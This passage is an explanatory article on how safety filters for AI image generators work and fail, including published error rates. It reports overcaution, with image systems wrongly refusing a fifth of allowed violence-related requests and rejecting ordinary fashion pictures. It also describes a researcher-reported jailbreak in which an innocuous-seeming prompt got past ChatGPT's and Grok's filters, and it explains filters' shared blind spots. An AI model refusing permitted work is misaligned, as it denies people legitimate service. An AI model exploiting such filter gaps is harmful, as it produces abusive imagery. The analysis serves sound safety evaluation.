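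Erasure needs a subject that can be named, but a name alone is not enough. "Violence" covers fistfights, battlefields and car crashes, and even "church" proved too broad for ESD. In the *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* tests, ESD also failed to suppress offensive words printed in pictures, although such words are plainly visible.

Erasing a harmful combination of concepts doesn't have to erase the concepts themselves. A child and a glass of wine are each harmless, but a picture of the child drinking the wine may not be. *Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, a 2025 ICLR conference paper, describes a method meant to erase only the combination. The method uses a language model to list combinations that express the same theme, then trains the generator to separate the visual features that occur together. The paper reports much less damage to the individual concepts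 than earlier methods caused.

This kind of erasure may be necessary even for some explicit harm. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite research which found that removing pictures from the training data does not fully prevent a generator from making abuse material, because the generator can combine abilities it learned separately. In such cases, the training data may never have contained the combination, and deleting more data would mean deleting harmless subjects.

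However, combination erasure still needs someone to name the theme. A set of 1,000 everyday objects contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, most of them innocent. A language model can suggest which combinations are likely to be harmful, but it will suggest the ones that people have already described. A child drinking wine is easy to recognize once "underage drinking" is on the list. The method therefore works best on implicit harm that a longer written rule could have made explicit.

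*GrOCE* (2025) takes a related approach, using a graph of the links between concepts to suppress a subject according to its context without retraining. In principle, this could help with an object that is harmful only when shown with certain other people or objects. But the experiments removed cartoon characters and art styles, which have names and a recognizable look, so they don't show whether the graph would detect an insult that depends on what the viewer knows.

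## How filters are combined in practice and what they cost

A company that runs its own image generator doesn't have to rely on erasure, because every request and every picture passes through its servers. It can use several filters in a row, so that one catches what another misses. Each extra filter also blocks some harmless requests, and companies publish less about these than about the harmful pictures they stop.

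### OpenAI's published figures

GPT-4o's image generator, released in March 2025, had three safeguards. The chat model could decline to call the image tool, classifiers could block the prompt or an uploaded picture, and a reasoning model checked the finished picture. OpenAI tested the system with and without the chat model's refusals. The table shows error rates calculated from OpenAI's scores, first without those refusals and then with them.

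| Test prompts | Unsafe picture produced | Allowed request refused |
|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Human testers, violence, abuse and hate only | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
| Human testers, erotic content only | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| Written by software | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

On the testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe pictures by 16 per 1,000 but added 85 wrong refusals per 1,000. Wrong refusals were most common for violence, abuse and hate, where the full system refused a fifth of allowed requests. OpenAI's rules depend most on context for these subjects. The company generally allows violence in art and fiction, and hate symbols in critical or educational settings.

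In the last row, prompts based on real-world use unexpectedly led to more unsafe pictures than prompts written to break the system. The real-world prompts are unlikely to be a representative sample of everyday requests, since OpenAI took them from across its safety categories.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) measures each filter separately. A text classifier checks the request, and a reasoning model checks the inputs and the finished picture. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, then had an AI grader judge each result ten times and used the consensus. In "thinking" mode, the generator reasons about the request before making the picture.

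| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged unsafe | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Unsafe pictures caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Unsafe pictures caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

Both modes would have shown an unsafe picture in just under 1% of attempts. The filters caught a smaller share in thinking mode, probably because OpenAI had trained that mode to turn forbidden requests into permitted pictures. If it does this most reliably for obvious requests, the remaining unsafe pictures will be harder to detect.

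OpenAI reports unsafe pictures for 1.09% of prompts with one version of ChatGPT Images 2.5 and 1.41% with the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. Neither improvement is statistically significant.

The results differ by category. The percentages for the better version are consistent with 172 blocked prompts and one unsafe picture shown for sexual prompts, and 25 blocked prompts and seven unsafe pictures shown for prompts about wrongdoing. If every blocked prompt would have led to an unsafe picture, the filters caught over 99% of the sexual pictures but only 78% of those about wrongdoing, where the harm often lies in what a picture helps someone do.

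OpenAI's grader also classified 87.7% of the pictures from hate prompts as safe, compared with 10.4% of those from sexual prompts. The generator may have softened the hateful requests, or the grader may have missed coded insults. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI gave no rate of wrong refusals for Images 2.0 or 2.5, so readers cannot tell whether the filters have become more accurate or only stricter.

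### Google and xAI

Google publishes less. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, lists filtered training data, safety training, product filters and tests by specialist teams. It gives no rate for unsafe pictures or wrong refusals, and neither does *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in June. Alessio and Segaran (2026) announced a newer model on 8 December in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*.

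Imagen, another of Google's image generators, uses separate filters to check both the prompt and the picture for sexual, hateful and violent content, and customers can adjust how strict the filtering is, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. The codes for dangerous, toxic and vulgar content apply only to prompts. If someone asks for a dangerous diagram in innocent words, the picture may not be checked for that category, although a broader filter for prohibited content does cover pictures.

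Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, warns in its terms of service that suggestive or coarse language may lead to responses involving sexual situations or violence. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) quotes this warning, which does not describe a filter. In January, after the bikini pictures on X, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and described its content moderation as failing. SpaceXAI may have changed its safeguards since.

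### Prompt filters that look for meaning

Latent Guard and GuardT2I, two academic systems from 2024, examine the text encoder's vectors for the prompt instead of searching for banned words. Latent Guard starts with a list of forbidden concepts. A small trained network turns the prompt and each concept into vectors, giving more weight to the words most relevant to that concept. The filter blocks the prompt if

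max over c of cos(h(prompt), h(c)) ≥ t

Here c is a concept on the list, h is the trained network and t is the threshold. If t is 0.5, the filter blocks a prompt with a similarity of 0.7 to "injury" and 0.1 to "hate". The network learns to place unsafe prompts near their concept and safe rewrites of them further away. The filter can therefore catch many synonyms, and an operator can add a concept without retraining the network.

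GuardT2I uses a language model to translate the encoder's vectors back into ordinary words. It then checks the translation for forbidden words and compares it with the original prompt. This works well against an adversarial prompt that reads as nonsense but has nearly the same vectors as a request for nudity, because the translation will mention nudity and won't match what the user typed.

Implied requests are harder for both designs. The prompt about a horse in ketchup would probably translate back into a similar sentence, with no forbidden word and no mismatch. Latent Guard would block it only if the prompt's vector lay close to "injury" or a similar concept. The picture becomes gory because of how the generator draws the scene, which neither filter checks.

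Later systems address part of this problem. SafeGuider (2025) classifies the vector at the end of the prompt, which summarizes the whole text, and tries to remove the risky part of a request instead of refusing the whole request. The detector in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* runs after image generation has begun, so it has some evidence of what the picture will contain, but its tests covered only nudity and violence, not coded insults.

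The large language model that OpenAI now uses to check requests can recognize slang and guess at a user's purpose, but it can't predict with certainty what the generator will draw. The product also checks the prompt together with any uploaded picture. This matters for edits because a request to swap two faces, for example, may be harmless or abusive depending on the photographs.

A filter that checks only the text will miss some unsafe pictures. In the Adversarial Nibbler contest, a filter that matched the human raters' judgments of the prompts would still have missed 44% of the unsafe pictures. OpenAI's text classifier missed 23% of them in standard mode and 52% in thinking mode. A check on the picture can make up for this if it doesn't miss the same cases.

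### How much extra layers help

Suppose three filters miss 20%, 30% and 10% of unsafe pictures. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same picture 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006 of the time, or 6 in every 1,000 unsafe pictures, compared with 100 for the best filter alone.

Now suppose that all three filters use the same image encoder, and that it gives 80 of the 1,000 unsafe pictures nearly the same vectors as harmless ones. All three filters miss those 80. To keep the same overall miss rates, they must also miss 120, 220 and 20 of the other 920. If these remaining errors are independent, the number missed by all three is

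80 + 920 × (120/920) × (220/920) × (20/920) ≈ 81

The three filters together now miss 81 pictures, only 19 fewer than the best one alone. Even a shared blind spot of 20 pictures would raise the number that all three miss from 6 to about 24. A fourth filter with the same encoder would barely help, because almost all the remaining misses are in the blind spot.

Stable Diffusion's checker, Q16 and MultiHeaded all rely on CLIP, so if CLIP doesn't distinguish a coded insult from decoration, the three together offer little more protection than one.

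OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 look much better. In standard mode, the prompt check missed 156 of the 685 unsafe pictures and the image check missed 87. If their errors were independent, about 20 pictures would get past both (156 × 87 / 685). The actual number was 27, a difference that chance could just about explain. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58. One check used text and the other used the picture, so it makes sense that they made mostly different mistakes.

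However, this comparison covers only harm that OpenAI's grader recognized. The grader is also an AI model, so it may miss the same implied harm as the filters. If the standard test also produced 100 unsafe pictures that the filters and the grader all missed, the filters' combined recall would be 658/785 = 84%, not 96%, and readers could not tell from the published results. Labels from people who know the codes would be a better test, but collecting them is slow and expensive.

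False alarms also accumulate across layers. If three filters each wrongly block 5% of safe pictures and their errors are independent, together they would block 14%. Independence therefore helps the filters catch more harm, but it also means they block more harmless requests.

### Mindgard's report on ChatGPT

In June 2026, the British AI security company Mindgard reported that a simple request that named nothing sexual or violent could lead ChatGPT to make graphic pictures. The pictures showed severe injuries, a woman tied up and gagged, and nudity. The BBC saw some of them and how the researchers had prompted the chatbot, but it did not publish the request. Graphic Online republished the BBC's account as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

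Mindgard's request was an implicitly adversarial prompt, with no forbidden subject for a prompt filter to detect. But the harm in the pictures was explicit, so the more serious failure was at the last layer, where a check on the finished picture should have been able to catch it.

Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply, though its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt. After the BBC contacted it, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers replied that, with further small changes, the prompt still produced disturbing pictures. According to the BBC, OpenAI was also adding measures to discourage the model from making images in response to such prompts.

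A fix aimed at one type of prompt has to cover every rewording of it. A better image check wouldn't depend on the wording, but OpenAI would have to make it stricter for everyone's images, including those of users who never tried that type of prompt.

The BBC's report doesn't give the number of attempts, so it shows that the filters could fail but not how often. Mindgard sells this kind of testing and therefore benefits from publicity about failures. Still, its findings don't contradict OpenAI's April figures for Images 2.0, in which 99.1% of attempts led to a safe result, because a fixed set of test prompts can't measure how filters handle a kind of request that its designers didn't include.

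In July, Mindgard reported that the method also worked on Grok. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the method, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true, because if one attempt in 20 succeeded, ten attempts would all fail about 60% of the time.

### Rare violations and many false alarms

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when unsafe pictures are rare. Suppose a service makes 10 million pictures a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

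| | Unsafe pictures | Safe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Blocked | 9,000 | 99,900 |
| Shown | 1,000 | 9,890,100 |

The filter blocks about 11 safe pictures for every unsafe one, so its precision is only 8% (9,000/108,900). If half the pictures were unsafe, as in many benchmarks, its precision would be 99%.

The operator could lower the threshold to catch more of the 1,000 unsafe pictures that get through. If this raised recall to 95% and the false positive rate to 5%, the filter would catch 500 more unsafe pictures and block 399,600 more safe ones, or about 800 safe pictures for each additional unsafe one caught.

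A stricter threshold can work well against explicit harm. In a test by Kharlapenko and colleagues, an automated method for bypassing filters produced nudity in 13% of pictures from an open generator with a lenient moderation threshold, and in none with a much stricter one. These figures count only forbidden pictures, so they don't show how many ordinary ones the stricter setting would block.

Implied harm worsens the tradeoff between missing harmful images and blocking innocent ones, because the scores of the two groups overlap. A classifier that doesn't distinguish an 88 used as a racist code from an 88 on a birthday cake gives both images similar scores, so a threshold low enough to block the first will usually block the second. Birthday cakes are far more common, so most of the images blocked this way would be innocent. Better evidence, such as the caption or the account's history, can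 separate the two.

In OpenAI's 2025 results on prompts based on real-world use, the chat model's refusals reduced unsafe pictures from 7.1% to 6.8% and raised wrong refusals from 0.4% to 0.7%. If these rates applied to the 10,000 unsafe and 9,990,000 safe requests in the example, the refusals would prevent 30 unsafe pictures a day and turn away about 30,000 more harmless requests. This estimate is rough because both changes are small enough that chance may explain part of them, and OpenAI doesn't specify which prompts each percentage covers. Still, a safeguard that wrongly refuses about five requests for each unsafe picture it prevents on an even mix of prompts could wrongly refuse a thousand when harm is rare.

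### Who gets refused

Filters mostly raise false alarms on innocent pictures that resemble forbidden ones, so some people encounter them much more often than others. Artists draw nudes and battles, medical teachers need pictures of wounds, and news editors illustrate wars. The swastika is a sacred symbol for many Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, and a group that documents racism against its own members may need to show the insults. A filter that looks only for features such as a symbol or blood will block all of these pictures.

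OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT make exceptions for scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts, but a filter must often infer the context from only a short prompt. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it is hard to separate graphic violence from creative, educational or documentary uses, and bullying from self-deprecating humor. It chose a more permissive policy for these cases than it used for DALL-E.

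Users of Google's Nano Banana Pro have complained that it wrongly rejects fashion pictures. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone in the lingerie trade writes that the model suddenly began to reject product pictures like those it had made for months. Another discussion there, *Nano Banana Pro*, contains similar complaints about ordinary fashion images. The posts can't show how common the problem is, and the first poster had a commercial interest in looser rules.

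An overall refusal rate can hide such problems. Suppose surgical illustrations make up 1 in 1,000 safe pictures and the filter blocks 40% of them. The people who make them would find the service unreliable, but those refusals would add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall false positive rate. Companies would need to publish refusal rates by subject to show whether this happens.

### Sending doubtful cases to slower review

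A service can reduce wrong refusals by using a fast filter for most pictures and sending the doubtful ones to a slower VLM or a person. In the example, the fast filter flags 108,900 pictures a day, and the table compares two ways of reviewing them. The six-second review time is roughly what Gemini 3 Flash took in the test by Song and colleagues. The person's review time and both prices are assumptions.

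| | Slower VLM | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Time per picture | 6 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Total work per day | 182 hours of processing | 908 hours, or about 113 full-time reviewers |
| Price | $0.001 per picture | $20 per hour |
| Cost per day | About $110 | About $18,000 |
| Delay for the user | Seconds | Minutes or hours, depending on the queue |

The VLM is much cheaper and fast enough to run before the user gets the picture. Its value as a second check depends on its accuracy on difficult cases. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 433 DALL-E 3 pictures related to hate, self-injury, suicide and violence, and found an overall precision of 0.49 and recall of 0.69. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless pictures.

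If Gemini reviewed the 108,900 flagged pictures with the same error rates, it would release about 82,000 of the 99,900 safe ones and about 2,800 of the 9,000 unsafe ones. This estimate is rough because the researchers' sample may be harder or easier to judge than a real queue, but it shows that the second review can undo some of the first filter's correct decisions. An operator might therefore let the VLM release pictures only in categories where it has proved reliable.

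People can use knowledge of a local code or a news event that the model lacks, but they don't always agree either. On the same 433 pictures, the human labelers' agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.34. A second reviewer would expose some of these disagreements but double the cost. Reviewing violent pictures can also distress people. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem with ChatGPT, told the BBC that the pictures left him "shaken, and in tears".

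OpenAI told the BBC that it combines automated systems with human review, but its system cards don't report how many decisions the reviewers change. The clearest description of human review is in OpenAI's card for Images 2.0 and covers biological misuse. Automated systems and people look for patterns in conversations, and the company suspends some of the accounts involved. This kind of review can take longer because no user is waiting for a picture.

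Slower review helps only with the pictures that are sent to it. A filter that doesn't recognize a code usually gives the picture a low score rather than a borderline one, so the picture never reaches the reviewer. Random checks would find few of these pictures. In the example, 1,000 of the nearly 9.9 million pictures the service shows are unsafe, so people who checked 10,000 at random would find about one.

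User reports are a more efficient way to find implied harm. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that people could use its generator to harass someone in ways that only the target would recognize, and asked people to report such abuse. The target can explain what the picture means or that they never agreed to it, but by then the picture already exists and someone has probably shared it.
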